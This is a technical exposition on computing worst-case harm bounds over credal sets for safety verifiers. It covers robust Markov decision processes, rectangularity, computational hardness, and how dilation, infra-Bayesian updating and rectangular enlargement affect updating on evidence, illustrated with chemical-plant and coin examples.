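Once the engineers have chosen a credal set, the verifier must find the largest probability of harm that any distribution in it allows. For a single step, this is a short calculation. Over many steps, the verifier can repeat the calculation if the unknowns at different steps are unrelated. If they are related, repeating it gives a bound that is never too low but can be far too high, and finding the exact worst case can take too long to be practical.

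### One step

Suppose the chemical plant has just restarted after maintenance. In an hour it will have failed, be under repair or be running normally. The engineers have an interval for the probability of each condition, based on data or expert judgement. For each condition, they also know the probability of harm by the end of the day. Failure itself counts as harm.

| Condition in an hour | Probability | Probability of harm from then on |
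|---|---|---|
| failure | 0.01 to 0.05 | 1 |
| repair | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.2 |
| normal | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.02 |

The three probabilities must also add up to one. The distributions that meet these constraints form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, or vertices. As with the single valve's two endpoints, the highest expected value lies at a corner. If the corners are $V_1,\dots,V_k$, every distribution in the set is a weighted average $P=\sum_i\lambda_iV_i$, and for any quantity $f$

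$$E_P[f]=\sum_i\lambda_i\,E_{V_i}[f]\;\le\;\max_i E_{V_i}[f],$$

because an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers averaged. The plant's polytope has four corners.

| Failure | Repair | Normal | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.055 |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.082 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.087 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.114 |

The upper probability of harm is therefore 0.114. With the nominal values 0.03, 0.17 and 0.80, the probability of harm is 0.080, so the nominal model would meet a limit of 0.1 but the set would not. Using all three upper bounds at once would give 0.127, which is higher than necessary because those probabilities add up to 1.20.

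### When checking the corners fails

Checking only the corners can miss the worst case when the quantity isn't linear in each unknown probability, usually because one unknown appears twice. Suppose a tank has two relief valves, and a pipe tears if exactly one of them opens. Both valves have the same unknown failure probability $p$ and fail independently, so the pipe tears with probability $2p(1-p)$. If $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.8, this probability is 0.42 and 0.32 at the two ends but 0.50 at $p=0.5$. A verifier that checked only the ends would wrongly confirm that the probability stays below a limit of 0.45.

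Some sets, such as the Kullback–Leibler balls of the previous section and balls in Euclidean distance, are curved and have no corners to list. An expected value still has its maximum on the boundary of such a set, but the verifier has to find it by numerical optimisation.

Other sets have too many corners. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, note that even intervals can produce exponentially many. If a step has twenty possible outcomes, each with a probability anywhere from 0 to 0.1, every corner gives probability 0.1 to ten of them and 0 to the rest, so there are 184,756 corners.

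For intervals, the verifier can find the worst corner without listing the others. It starts by giving each condition its lowest probability. In the plant this uses 0.81 and leaves 0.19 to distribute. The most harmful condition comes first, so failure rises by 0.04 to its upper limit of 0.05. Repair is next and takes the remaining 0.15, which brings it to 0.25. Normal running stays at 0.70, and the result is

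$$0.05\times1+0.25\times0.2+0.70\times0.02=0.114.$$

No other distribution in the set is worse, because any further change would have to move probability from a more harmful outcome to a less harmful one. The computation is mainly sorting the outcomes, which is fast even for thousands of them.

The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives this algorithm and a similar one for sets that limit the sum of the absolute differences from a nominal distribution. If that limit is 0.08, the verifier moves half of it, 0.04, from normal running to failure, and the probability of harm becomes 0.119. The calculation is simpler for a contamination set. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the worst case gives 99 per cent of the weight to the nominal probability of harm, 0.080, and 1 per cent to certain harm, which makes the probability 0.089.

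### From one step to many

A Markov decision process models a system that moves between states. In each state $s$, a policy chooses an action $a$, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on $s$ and $a$. A robust Markov decision process replaces each distribution over next states with a set of distributions $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. In an interval Markov decision process, lower and upper limits on each transition probability define this set, as for the restarted plant.

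Ordinary Markov decision processes are solved backwards from the end by the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, extended it to sets of distributions. If $V_n(s)$ is the best total reward that a policy can guarantee from step $n$ onwards, then

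$$V_n(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+V_{n+1}(s')\big],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward. This is the worst-case rule applied one step at a time.

A verifier that checks a finished policy $\pi$ has no actions to choose, and it wants the largest probability of harm instead of the smallest reward. Let $H_k(s)$ be the upper probability of harm within $k$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 in every harmful state, and $H_0$ is 0 everywhere else. In the other states,

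$$H_{k+1}(s)=\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,\pi(s))}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,H_k(s').$$

The calculation for the restarted plant is one such update. The values 1, 0.2 and 0.02 would come from earlier passes of the same procedure. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) describes it for intervals. Since the true order of the states is unknown at the start, each pass ranks them by their current estimates, picks the worst distributions for that ranking and updates the estimates. The paper proves that the passes converge to valid lower and upper limits for every state.

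The set adds little computation when each single-step problem is easy. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, claimed robustness "at practically no extra computing cost". But in Iyengar's early tests, with 500 states and ten actions, the robust method took almost twice as long as the ordinary one, about 8.8 seconds against 4.7. With 2,000 states it took nearly five times as long, although Iyengar had not optimised either program.

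### Checking a bound without trusting the solver

The verifier computes the worst-case probability of harm within a fixed number of steps by making one pass per step. For harm at any time in the future, the estimate approaches the worst-case probability from below with repeated passes, so a verifier that stops early underestimates it.

Stopping too early can cause an enormous error. Suppose a plant fails with probability one in ten million each hour and otherwise keeps running, so it will eventually fail with probability one. A program that stops when a pass changes no value by more than one in a million will stop after the first pass and report a failure probability of one in ten million. Meggendorfer and colleagues criticise two tools, PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl, for stopping without any guarantee of precision. Their method bounds the remaining error at every point in the computation for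 a broad class of sets.

A certificate can avoid the problem, because proving an upper limit is easier than finding the exact value. Suppose someone proposes a non-negative number $U(s)$ for each state, with $U=1$ in every harmful state. The checker only has to confirm that, in every other state,

$$U(s)\;\ge\;\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,\pi(s))}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,U(s').$$

If this holds, $U(s)$ is at least the upper probability of harm over any number of steps. The proof is by induction. $H_0$ is nowhere above $U$, and if $H_k$ is nowhere above $U$, one more update gives an $H_{k+1}$ that is nowhere above $U$ either. Given $U=0.2$ for repair and $U=0.02$ for normal running, the checker would accept a proposed value of 0.12 for the restarted plant and reject 0.10. The check needs only one update per state and is valid even if the program that produced the numbers is faulty.

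### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation picks the worst distribution separately for each state and action. This gives the exact worst case only if every combination of these choices belongs to the set of models, so that the whole set is a product:

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{P}(s,a).$$

This condition is called rectangularity. Under it, the current choice of distribution does not restrict later ones. The immediate reward does not depend on later distributions either, so, as Iyengar proves, the minimum over the whole future splits into a minimum over the current step and a minimum over the rest.

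Suppose a batch of chemicals goes through a heating phase and a cooling phase. It fails with probability $t$ during heating and, if it survives, with probability $0.1-t$ during cooling. The engineers know only that $t$ is some number between 0 and 0.1. The total probability of failure is

$$1-(1-t)(0.9+t)=0.1-t(0.1-t).$$

This is never above 0.10, which it reaches at $t=0$ and $t=0.1$.

A verifier that works backwards step by step uses an interval from 0 to 0.1 for the failure probability in each phase. It assigns 0.1 to cooling and then 0.1 to heating, and obtains $1-0.9\times0.9=0.19$. These values would require $t$ to be 0.1 during heating and 0 during cooling. The result is still a sound upper bound, because the enlarged set, which lets $t$ differ between phases, contains every model with a single $t$. But with a safety threshold of 0.15, the verifier would reject a process whose failure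 probability cannot exceed 0.10.

The enlargement can even create uncertainty about something the engineers know exactly. Iyengar gives a two-step version of Ellsberg's urn, with blue and green balls in place of black and yellow. Someone draws a ball and first reveals only whether it is green. If it is not, they then reveal whether it is red or blue. The ball is red with probability 1/3 whatever the mix of blue and green. But if the verifier treats the mix as a separate unknown at each step, it can use an urn without blue balls for one step and an urn without green balls for the other. The probability of red then ranges from 1/9 to 1.

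The worst case is often the same whether or not an unknown can change between visits to the same state. Iyengar showed this for rewards over an infinite future, provided the set is rectangular and the policy depends only on the current state. The least favourable distribution in a state is then the same on every visit. If a certificate covers a fixed number of hours, the least favourable distribution can depend on the time left, so a bound that lets the unknown vary may be too high for an unknown that stays fixed.

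### Linking the actions in one state

A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, allows unknowns to be linked across the actions available in one state but not across states. Suppose that when the pressure is high, the controller must choose between two valves made of different alloys. Valve A fails more often in acid, and valve B fails more often in alkali.

If the verifier takes into account that both valves depend on the same fluid, a controller that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin again has a failure probability of 0.03, while one that always uses the same valve cannot guarantee a failure probability below 0.05. The best policy under s-rectangularity may therefore have to be random, whereas a deterministic policy is always sufficient under full rectangularity.

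This requires that the fluid not depend on the outcome of the coin toss. Suilen and colleagues point out that papers often leave this assumption unstated, and they give an example in which it changes the guaranteed reward. The guaranteed reward is 75 if an imagined opponent has to set the unknown value before seeing the action, and 55 if the opponent can set it afterwards.

The additional computation is modest for many common sets. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) studies sets in which the actions in each state share a total budget for deviations from a nominal model. Its algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than the algorithms for ordinary Markov decision processes.

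### Unknowns shared between states

The problem becomes much harder when states share unknowns, as they share $t$ in the batch process. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) classified these problems for discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive. Their results for convex sets are as follows.

| Unknowns may be linked | Evaluating a fixed policy | Policies that may be needed for the best guarantee |
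|---|---|---|
| nowhere | polynomial time | deterministic, based on the current state |
| across actions in one state | polynomial time | random, based on the current state |
| across states | NP-hard | random, based on the whole history |

No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

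A larger version of the torn-pipe example shows why the worst case is hard to compute. Suppose a plant has many valves, each with its own unknown failure probability between 0 and 1, and a list of pairs that must open together. A pressure surge hits one pair at random and causes harm if exactly one of its valves opens. The probability of harm is linear in each valve's failure probability when the others are held fixed, so there is a worst case in which every valve is either certain to open or certain to stay shut. Finding it means dividing the valves into two groups so that as many pairs as possible are split between them. This is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard, and 100 valves can be divided in about $10^{30}$ ways.

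With three valves and all three pairs, any division of the valves into two groups splits at most two pairs, so the upper probability of harm is 2/3. A verifier can avoid searching over divisions by treating a valve as a new unknown in each pair. All three pairs can then be split, so the verifier's upper bound is 1, which holds for any probability.

Even approximate evaluation is usually NP-hard, as *Non-Rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* notes. The paper gives a polynomial-time method for one exception, a class of sets bounded by a norm, which measures the overall size of the deviation from a nominal model. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved that, without restrictions on the rewards, the two kinds of rectangular set are the only tractable ones. An engineer who needs to link unknowns across states must therefore rely on some special feature of the problem.

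One such feature is a small number of shared unknowns, which lets the verifier divide their range into pieces and treat each piece as rectangular. In the batch process, if $t$ is between 0 and 0.05, heating fails with probability at most 0.05 and cooling with probability at most 0.1, so the total is at most 0.145. The same limit holds for $t$ between 0.05 and 0.1. Splitting the range in two therefore lowers the bound from 0.19 to 0.145, and splitting it into ten equal pieces lowers it to 0.109. Parameter lifting, which Suilen and colleagues list among the techniques for models with named parameters, works this way. The number of pieces multiplies with each unknown, so using ten pieces for each of six unknowns requires a million analyses.

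If the unknown has only a few possible values, such as acid or alkali, the verifier can analyse a finished policy once for each value and take the worst result. Designing the policy is harder. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) shows that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with only two possible models, if the policy must be deterministic and depend only on the current state and the time. This favours letting a developer search for a policy by any method and having the verifier only check it.

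In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Suilen and Pérez (2026) find a similar gap for rectangular sets described by linear inequalities, the format engineers usually use. They prove that a verifier can compute the exact worst-case value of a fixed policy in polynomial time. Deciding whether any policy reaches a given value is at least as hard as solving parity games, a class of two-player games for which nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm despite decades of work. If the discount factor is fixed in advance, however, a standard method that repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy runs in polynomial time.

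### When the controller cannot see the state

So far we have assumed that the controller can observe the plant's state. In practice it may have only a pressure gauge and a record of past commands. A partially observable Markov decision process models this by giving the controller observations that depend on the hidden state. Suilen and colleagues report that finding the best policy over an infinite future is then undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. This is true even when all the probabilities are known exactly, so the version with sets of distributions is at least as hard.

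Whether an unknown stays fixed now matters too. If the fluid never changes, a controller that has seen valve A fail repeatedly can infer that the fluid is probably acidic and switch to valve B. If the fluid can change before every command, the controller can't infer the current fluid from past failures. The two assumptions can give different guarantees even for rectangular sets, so the certificate has to state which one it uses. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) treats the problem as a game in which the controller has incomplete information and an opponent picks the distributions.

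Checking a given controller is easier if its memory has finitely many settings. The verifier can then treat each pair of plant state and memory setting as one state of a larger model. A plant with 1,000 states and a controller with 1,000 memory settings produce a million combined states. Each plant state appears in a thousand of these, with the same unknown probabilities each time. If the verifier lets those probabilities differ between copies, the bound may again be too high. The method is impractical for a large neural network whose memory consists of many real numbers, because the list of memory settings would be too long to use.

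### What current tools can handle

Most software for robust models supports only intervals. According to Suilen and colleagues, as of 2024 the general-purpose model checkers PRISM and Storm offered basic analysis of interval models, and tools for other kinds of set were scarce. *IntervalMDP.jl*, a package by Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024), runs the updates in parallel on CPUs or GPUs. The updates work well in parallel because the verifier can update each state independently within a pass.

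The prototype by Meggendorfer and colleagues handles a wider range of sets, including balls of several shapes, and can solve models with a million states in under a minute. Earlier methods translated the model into a game and listed every corner of each set as a possible move for the opponent. The prototype computes the worst distribution in each state as needed, which makes it several orders of magnitude faster. Some of the test models came from standard benchmark collections, and the researchers added uncertainty sets to them.

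Models of physical systems tend to have fewer states but far more transitions. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) analyses a drone that must reach a target safely despite disturbances and a spacecraft that must follow a trajectory. A separate tool first converted these continuous systems into interval models by dividing the possible conditions into cells. The drone models have 787 to 2,430 states and 0.52 to 14.9 million transitions, and the spacecraft models have 3,200 to 7,200 states and one to six million transitions. Each analysis ran with eight processors and 64 GB of memory. The specifications were written in temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "always avoid the obstacle and eventually reach the target". The choice of formula also affected the running time.

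Many of these methods require engineers to know which transitions are possible, even if they don't know the probabilities. In the usual definition of an interval model, every listed transition must have a lower limit above zero. This requirement can change the worst-case result. Suppose a repair succeeds in any given hour with a probability between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, it never succeeds. If the engineers replace 0 with 0.001 to meet the requirement, the repair eventually succeeds with probability one in the model, even in the worst case. Meggendorfer and colleagues offer methods for some models in which a transition may be impossible, but these sometimes lack either the usual speed or a guarantee of precision.

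The number of cells also limits how much of the world a model can include. A drone's position and velocity in three dimensions are six numbers, and dividing each into ten ranges gives a million cells. Adding a second drone raises that to a trillion. A million cells may be enough for a valve controller or a single vehicle with a coarse grid, but a model that included the plant's operators, its suppliers and the weather would be far too large unless someone proved that most of the detail could be left out.

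## Updating the set when new evidence arrives

Once a plant is running, its engineers see evidence they did not have when they chose the credal set. The standard way to update the set is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it and keep all the results. This can leave the set as wide as before, even after a million observations. It can also widen the set no matter what the engineers observe, and a controller that relies on the updated set may then abandon a plan that there was good reason to adopt.

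### Conditioning every member

Suppose every member of a credal set $\mathcal{C}$ gives the evidence $B$ a positive probability. The updated set is

$$\mathcal{C}_B=\{P(\,\cdot\mid B):P\in\mathcal{C}\}.$$

Walley's generalised Bayes rule gives the same bounds without listing the members. The updated lower expectation of a quantity $f$ is the number $\mu$ that solves

$$\underline{E}\big(1_B\,(f-\mu)\big)=0,$$

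where $1_B$ is 1 if $B$ occurs and 0 otherwise. In terms of bets, $\mu$ is the highest price one would agree to pay for $f$ if the deal is off whenever $B$ fails to occur.

If the original set contains the real process, then conditioning every member on the new evidence gives a set that contains the real process conditioned on that evidence. Any bound that holds over the updated set therefore also holds in reality.

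However, the engineers may learn very little this way. If the set allows the relief valve any fixed failure probability between 0.01 and 0.05, the upper bound is still 0.05 after 20,000 failures in a million commands. The member with 0.02 made these data more than $10^{5000}$ times as probable as the member with 0.05 did, but conditioning each member separately discards that comparison.

The engineers can fix this by dropping members that predicted the data too poorly, as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail does with its plausibility threshold, though this carries a small chance of dropping the real process. A threshold does not help when all members predicted the evidence equally well but disagree about what it means.

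### Two coins that match

Let X be a fair coin and Y an independent coin that lands heads with unknown probability $q$, anywhere from 0 to 1. Someone tosses both coins and reveals only whether they match.

| X | Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | $q/2$ |
| heads | tails | $(1-q)/2$ |
| tails | heads | $q/2$ |
| tails | tails | $(1-q)/2$ |

The probability of a match is $q/2+(1-q)/2=1/2$ for every $q$, so a match doesn't favour any member of the set over another. Before the announcement, X is heads with probability exactly 1/2. After a match the probability is

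$$P(\text{X heads}\mid\text{match})=\frac{q/2}{1/2}=q,$$

and after a mismatch it is $1-q$. In both cases it can be anything from 0 to 1.

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect, called dilation, in 1993. An observation dilates an event $A$ if, for every possible result $B$,

$$\underline{P}(A\mid B)\le\underline{P}(A)\le\overline{P}(A)\le\overline{P}(A\mid B),$$

and the dilation is strict if the outer inequalities are strict.

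Counterintuitively, the announcement can make the observer less certain about X whatever it says, because an observer who doesn't know $q$ can't tell whether it favors heads or tails. The announcement is evidence about X unless $q$ is exactly 1/2. If $q$ is 0.9, a match is a strong sign of heads, and if $q$ is 0.1, it is an equally strong sign of tails.

The same thing can happen to a safety bound. Suppose a tank has a fault with probability 0.001, and an indicator light is wired either correctly, so that it is on only when there is a fault, or in reverse. The engineers have no grounds for assigning a probability to either wiring. If the light is on, a fault is certain under correct wiring and impossible under reversed wiring. If the light is off, the opposite holds. Either reading therefore raises the upper probability of a fault from 0.001 to 1. A verifier with a limit of 0.03 would issue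 the certificate before the reading and withdraw it afterwards.

Repeated observation would help here, because a light that comes on once in a thousand readings is probably wired correctly. But *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in certain robust Bayesian models dilation persists as data grows without limit, and derives the rate at which it occurs.

### A plan that does not survive the evidence

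Suppose an agent hears whether the coins match and can then take a bet that pays 1 if X is heads, or decline and receive 0.4. Before the announcement, the agent can choose among four plans.

| After a match | After a mismatch | Expected payoff | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| bet | bet | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| bet | decline | $0.2+q/2$ | 0.2 |
| decline | bet | $0.7-q/2$ | 0.2 |
| decline | decline | 0.4 | 0.4 |

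The worst-case rule selects the plan of always betting, which has an expected payoff of 0.5 for every $q$. Then the agent learns that the coins match and conditions every member of the set. Betting now has a worst-case expected payoff of 0, because $q$ might be 0, and declining is worth 0.4, so the agent declines. It would also have declined after a mismatch. It therefore gets 0.4 either way, although it originally preferred a plan worth 0.5 and has learned nothing that counts against it.

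Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. If an agent foresees it, the agent would do better not to listen, and would give up as much as 0.1 to avoid the announcement. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that this conflicts with Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good's result that, for an agent with a single prior, free information is worth having before a final decision.

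The conflict arises only if the set is wide enough and the agent reconsiders its plan. If the agent knew that $q$ lay between 0.45 and 0.55, betting would still be worth at least 0.45 after a match, so the agent would keep to the plan. As with Elga's two bets, a verifier can avoid the problem by checking a fixed policy as a whole, but not if the controller replans as it goes or a safeguard approves one action at a time.

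### Keeping the value of excluded branches

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a fix in 2020 as part of infra-Bayesianism. When the agent learns that the coins match, it stops considering outcomes in which they differ. But the agent chose its plan partly because of what the plan would earn in those outcomes under each value of $q$. Kosoy and Appel therefore keep a record of those earnings. A probability distribution cannot store this record, so they use a slightly richer object.

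An a-measure is a pair $(m,b)$. The first part, $m$, is a scaled probability distribution, so it gives each outcome a non-negative weight, but the weights need not add up to one. The second part, $b$, is a non-negative constant called the offset. If payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the value of a payoff function $f$ under the a-measure is

$$m(f)+b,\qquad\text{where } m(f)=\sum_x m(x)\,f(x).$$

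The lower expectation over a set $H$ of such pairs is the smallest of these values:

$$\underline{E}_H(f)=\min_{(m,b)\in H}\,[\,m(f)+b\,].$$

An ordinary credal set is the case in which the weights of every $m$ add up to one and every offset is zero.

An infradistribution is a set of this kind that, like a credal set, is non-empty, closed and convex. It is normalised, so constant payoffs of 0 and 1 have lower expectations of 0 and 1 respectively. It also contains every element that one could add without reducing any lower expectation, so two infradistributions with the same lower expectations are the same set. These elements can include some with negative weights, as long as the offset is large enough to prevent a negative value. Those with negative weights never determine the minimum, which can always be found among the ordinary a-measures. A further technical condition makes the lower expectation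 vary continuously with the payoffs.

Infradistributions generalise credal sets, as nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* notes. An ordinary expected value is linear, so the value of an even mixture of two payoff functions is the average of their values. Under an infradistribution, the mixture's value can be higher than that average but not lower. Conversely, a rule for valuing payoffs comes from exactly one infradistribution if it has this property, is normalised and continuous, and never assigns a lower value when payoffs rise.

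Now suppose the agent learns $B$, and let $g$ be the payoff its plan would have given outside $B$. The update removes the weight of every outcome outside $B$ and adds the value of those outcomes to the offset:

$$(m,b)\;\longmapsto\;\big(m_B,\;\;b+m(1_{\text{not }B}\;g)\big),$$

where $m_B$ is the part of $m$ that lies in $B$.

For the coins, each $q$ starts as an ordinary distribution with a zero offset. After a match, the outcome "both heads" keeps the weight $q/2$ and "both tails" keeps $(1-q)/2$. If the agent had planned to bet after a mismatch, it would have won when X was heads and Y was tails, so the offset becomes $(1-q)/2$. The two options now have these values:

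$$\text{bet: }\;\frac q2+\frac{1-q}2=0.5,\qquad \text{decline: }\;0.4\times\frac12+\frac{1-q}2=0.7-\frac q2.$$

Betting is worth 0.5 for every $q$, while declining is worth 0.2 in the worst case, at $q=1$, so the agent bets, as planned. If $q$ is low, betting is a poor choice after a match but would have been a good one after a mismatch, and the offset accounts for this.

These values, 0.5 and 0.2, are the same as those of the first and third plans before the announcement. The values always match, because the value of a complete plan is the value of $f$ inside $B$ plus the value of $g$ outside it. The agent therefore ranks its options after the update as it ranked the corresponding plans before.

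However, the update alone does not lead the agent to the best plan. If the agent had intended to decline after a mismatch, the offset would be 0.2 for every $q$. Betting after a match would then be worth 0.2 and declining 0.4, so the agent would decline and follow the second-best of the four plans. It must first choose the best plan as a whole to get 0.5.

### Renormalisation and Bayes' rule

After the update, the lower expectations of the payoffs 0 and 1 may no longer be 0 and 1. Write $f_Bg$ for the payoff that equals $f$ in $B$ and $g$ elsewhere. Renormalising subtracts a constant and divides by another:

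$$\underline{E}_{H|B}(f)=\frac{\underline{E}_H(f_Bg)-\underline{E}_H(0_Bg)}{\underline{E}_H(1_Bg)-\underline{E}_H(0_Bg)}.$$

For the coins, the worst-case value of receiving 0 after a match is 0, and that of receiving 1 is 0.5. The division therefore doubles the values of the options, making betting worth 1 and declining worth 0.4. Betting still ranks above declining. Its value of 1 means that, taking the other branch into account, the bet is worth as much in the worst case as a sure payoff of 1, not that X is certain to be heads.

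If $H$ contains a single probability distribution $P$, every option has the same offset, so subtraction removes it. The denominator becomes $P(B)$, and

$$\underline{E}_{H|B}(f)=\frac{E_P[1_B\,f]}{P(B)}=E_P[f\mid B].$$

This is Bayes' rule. The planned payoff $g$ has dropped out, so someone with a single prior can ignore branches that are no longer possible. When the set has several members, the offset usually differs between them and can change which one is the worst case.

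For a fixed $g$, updating on two pieces of evidence in turn gives the same result as updating once on both. If the evidence is noisy, each outcome keeps a fraction of its weight equal to the probability of the observation given that outcome, and the rest goes into the offset.

The denominator measures how much is still at stake in $B$, which matters when an agent has a prior over several sets. The infra-Bayesian update multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the amount at stake under that hypothesis, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. If the amount at stake is zero under every hypothesis, the update fails, just as Bayes' rule fails for evidence of probability zero.

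These weights do not always behave like degrees of belief. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one that allows every distribution and one that assigns $B$ probability 1/2. If the planned payoff outside $B$ is 0, the first hypothesis has a worst-case value of 0 whatever the payoff in $B$, because $B$ might never occur. Nothing is at stake under that hypothesis, so it loses all its weight when $B$ does occur. If the planned payoff outside $B$ is 1, the amount at stake is 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/2 under the second, and the weight of the first rises to 2/3. The evidence is the same in both cases, so an operator who read these weights as the probabilities of the two hypotheses would be misled.

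### One belief for many specifications

The updated infradistribution therefore depends on the agent's preferences and on what it would have done had the evidence been different. In the coin example, four plans for a mismatch give these values after a match, before renormalisation.

| Planned for a mismatch | Bet on heads | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, for a payoff of 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| decline, for 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
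| bet on heads | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| bet on tails | 0 | 0.2 |

This is acceptable for an agent with a single goal, but a verifier usually has to check several specifications. At the chemical plant, one might limit the probability that the tank bursts and another the probability that toxic gas escapes. With conditioned distributions, the verifier updates the set once and can then compute a bound for any specification, including one that a regulator adds later. With infra-Bayesian updating, each specification needs its own offset.

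If the specifications are known in advance, the extra work is modest. An update leaves the same weights for every specification, so for a credal set with finitely many corners the verifier can store one set of weights per corner and one offset per specification. Adding a specification later is harder because its offset depends on the harm that would have occurred in branches already excluded. The verifier can calculate that offset only if it still has the original set, the history and the controller's policy for those branches. If it keeps all three, it can also skip updating and compute the bound for the whole policy from the start.

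The two methods also suit different safety limits. Suppose an alarm goes off with probability at most 0.01, and the controller's policy after an alarm leads to a burst with probability 0.9. This adds at most 0.009 to the overall probability of a burst, so the policy can meet an overall limit of 0.03 if it is otherwise safe. Under an infra-Bayesian update, it still meets that limit after the alarm. But the people near the tank now face a 0.9 probability of a burst, and they would probably want the controller to meet a limit that applies after each alarm. To check such a limit, the verifier needs to condition on the alarm and can ignore the branches in which it did not go off.

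An agent should keep its original plan if it has only learned which branch it is in. But if it has discovered that its model was poor, it has much less reason to trust its earlier ranking of plans. Agents that keep reasoning as they act may also have good grounds for trusting their later judgement. However, regret guarantees evaluate a learner's whole policy from the start, by comparing its total reward with a benchmark. An algorithm designed to meet such a guarantee therefore has reason to use an update that preserves its initial ranking of policies.

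### Enlarging the set

Economists found another way to make plans and later choices agree. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) assume that an agent follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for the worst-case rule after every possible observation. They also require that only branches that are still possible affect the agent's preferences, a requirement that the infra-Bayesian update violates. If all payoffs come at the end, such an agent is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of priors is rectangular and it updates the set by conditioning every member.

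Rectangularity here is the property that made step-by-step calculation exact for robust Markov decision processes. Suppose an observation has two possible results, $B$ and not $B$. The set is rectangular if it contains every combination

$$m(B)\,P(\,\cdot\mid B)+m(\text{not }B)\,P'(\,\cdot\mid\text{not }B),$$

where $m$, $P$ and $P'$ are any three members. One member gives the probabilities of the two results, and two others, possibly different, give the predictions after each.

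The original set in the coin example is not rectangular. In it, X is heads with probability $q$ after a match and $1-q$ after a mismatch, so a low probability after one result requires a high probability after the other. A rectangular set would also include a distribution under which X is tails after both results.

Any set can be enlarged to the smallest rectangular set that contains it. For the coins, the enlarged set allows any probability of heads after a match and, separately, any probability after a mismatch. Always betting then has a worst-case value of 0, and always declining is worth 0.4. The agent therefore plans to decline, and does so. This removes the inconsistency but lowers the guaranteed value from 0.5 to 0.4. The enlarged set also contains distributions under which X is heads with probability 0 or 1, although X is known to be fair.

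Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, interpret this enlargement as adding experts to a group. Each distribution is one expert's opinion, and the group gains members until the set of opinions is rectangular. They present this as a precautionary way to combine opinions that avoids sure regret. For the coins, some of the new experts would deny that X is fair.

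Whether a set is rectangular depends on the order in which information arrives. Suppose the agent learns how Y landed instead of whether the coins match. The probability that Y is heads is still unknown, but X is still heads with probability 1/2 after either result. The original set is rectangular for this observation. Engineers who enlarge a set in this way therefore need to know in advance what the controller will observe and when, since a sensor added later may require a larger set.

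Engineers can specify a separate set of transition probabilities for each step. Epstein and Schneider note that these one-step sets can be chosen freely and together determine a unique rectangular set. Conditioning every member therefore causes no conflict between plan and action in interval models whose unknowns can vary independently. When steps share an unknown, enlarging the set to make it rectangular widens the bound, as it did for the batch process of heating and cooling.

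The smooth model uses a different decision rule, which averages a curved function of each member's expected value. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that it too needs a condition similar to rectangularity if choices are to be consistent over time and independent of excluded branches.

### Conditioning only some members

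Another approach still applies Bayes' rule, but only to the members of the set that support the plan. After a match, betting is worth at least 0.4 if $q$ is at least 0.4, so the agent could drop every lower value of $q$. After a mismatch, it would drop every value above 0.6. The agent then bets in both cases. The method works for sets that are not rectangular.

This gives a decision-maker a coherent way to act, but a verifier can't use the result as a credal set. A match has probability 1/2 whatever $q$ is, so it is no evidence against $q=0.1$. The agent would drop that value only because it conflicts with the plan. If $q$ is 0.1, every distribution left in the set gives X a probability of at least 0.4 of being heads after a match, but the true probability is 0.1. A certificate based on that set could be false even though the original set contained the real process.

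Conditioning every member and enlarging the set both preserve coverage. An infra-Bayesian update also does, in the sense that each original member still has a corresponding a-measure in the result. The choice among the three depends on the verifier's task. A verifier that needs the probability of harm given what has happened, for specifications that may change, should condition every member, although the bound may widen. Infra-Bayesian updating gives the better guarantee for a controller that replans towards one fixed goal.

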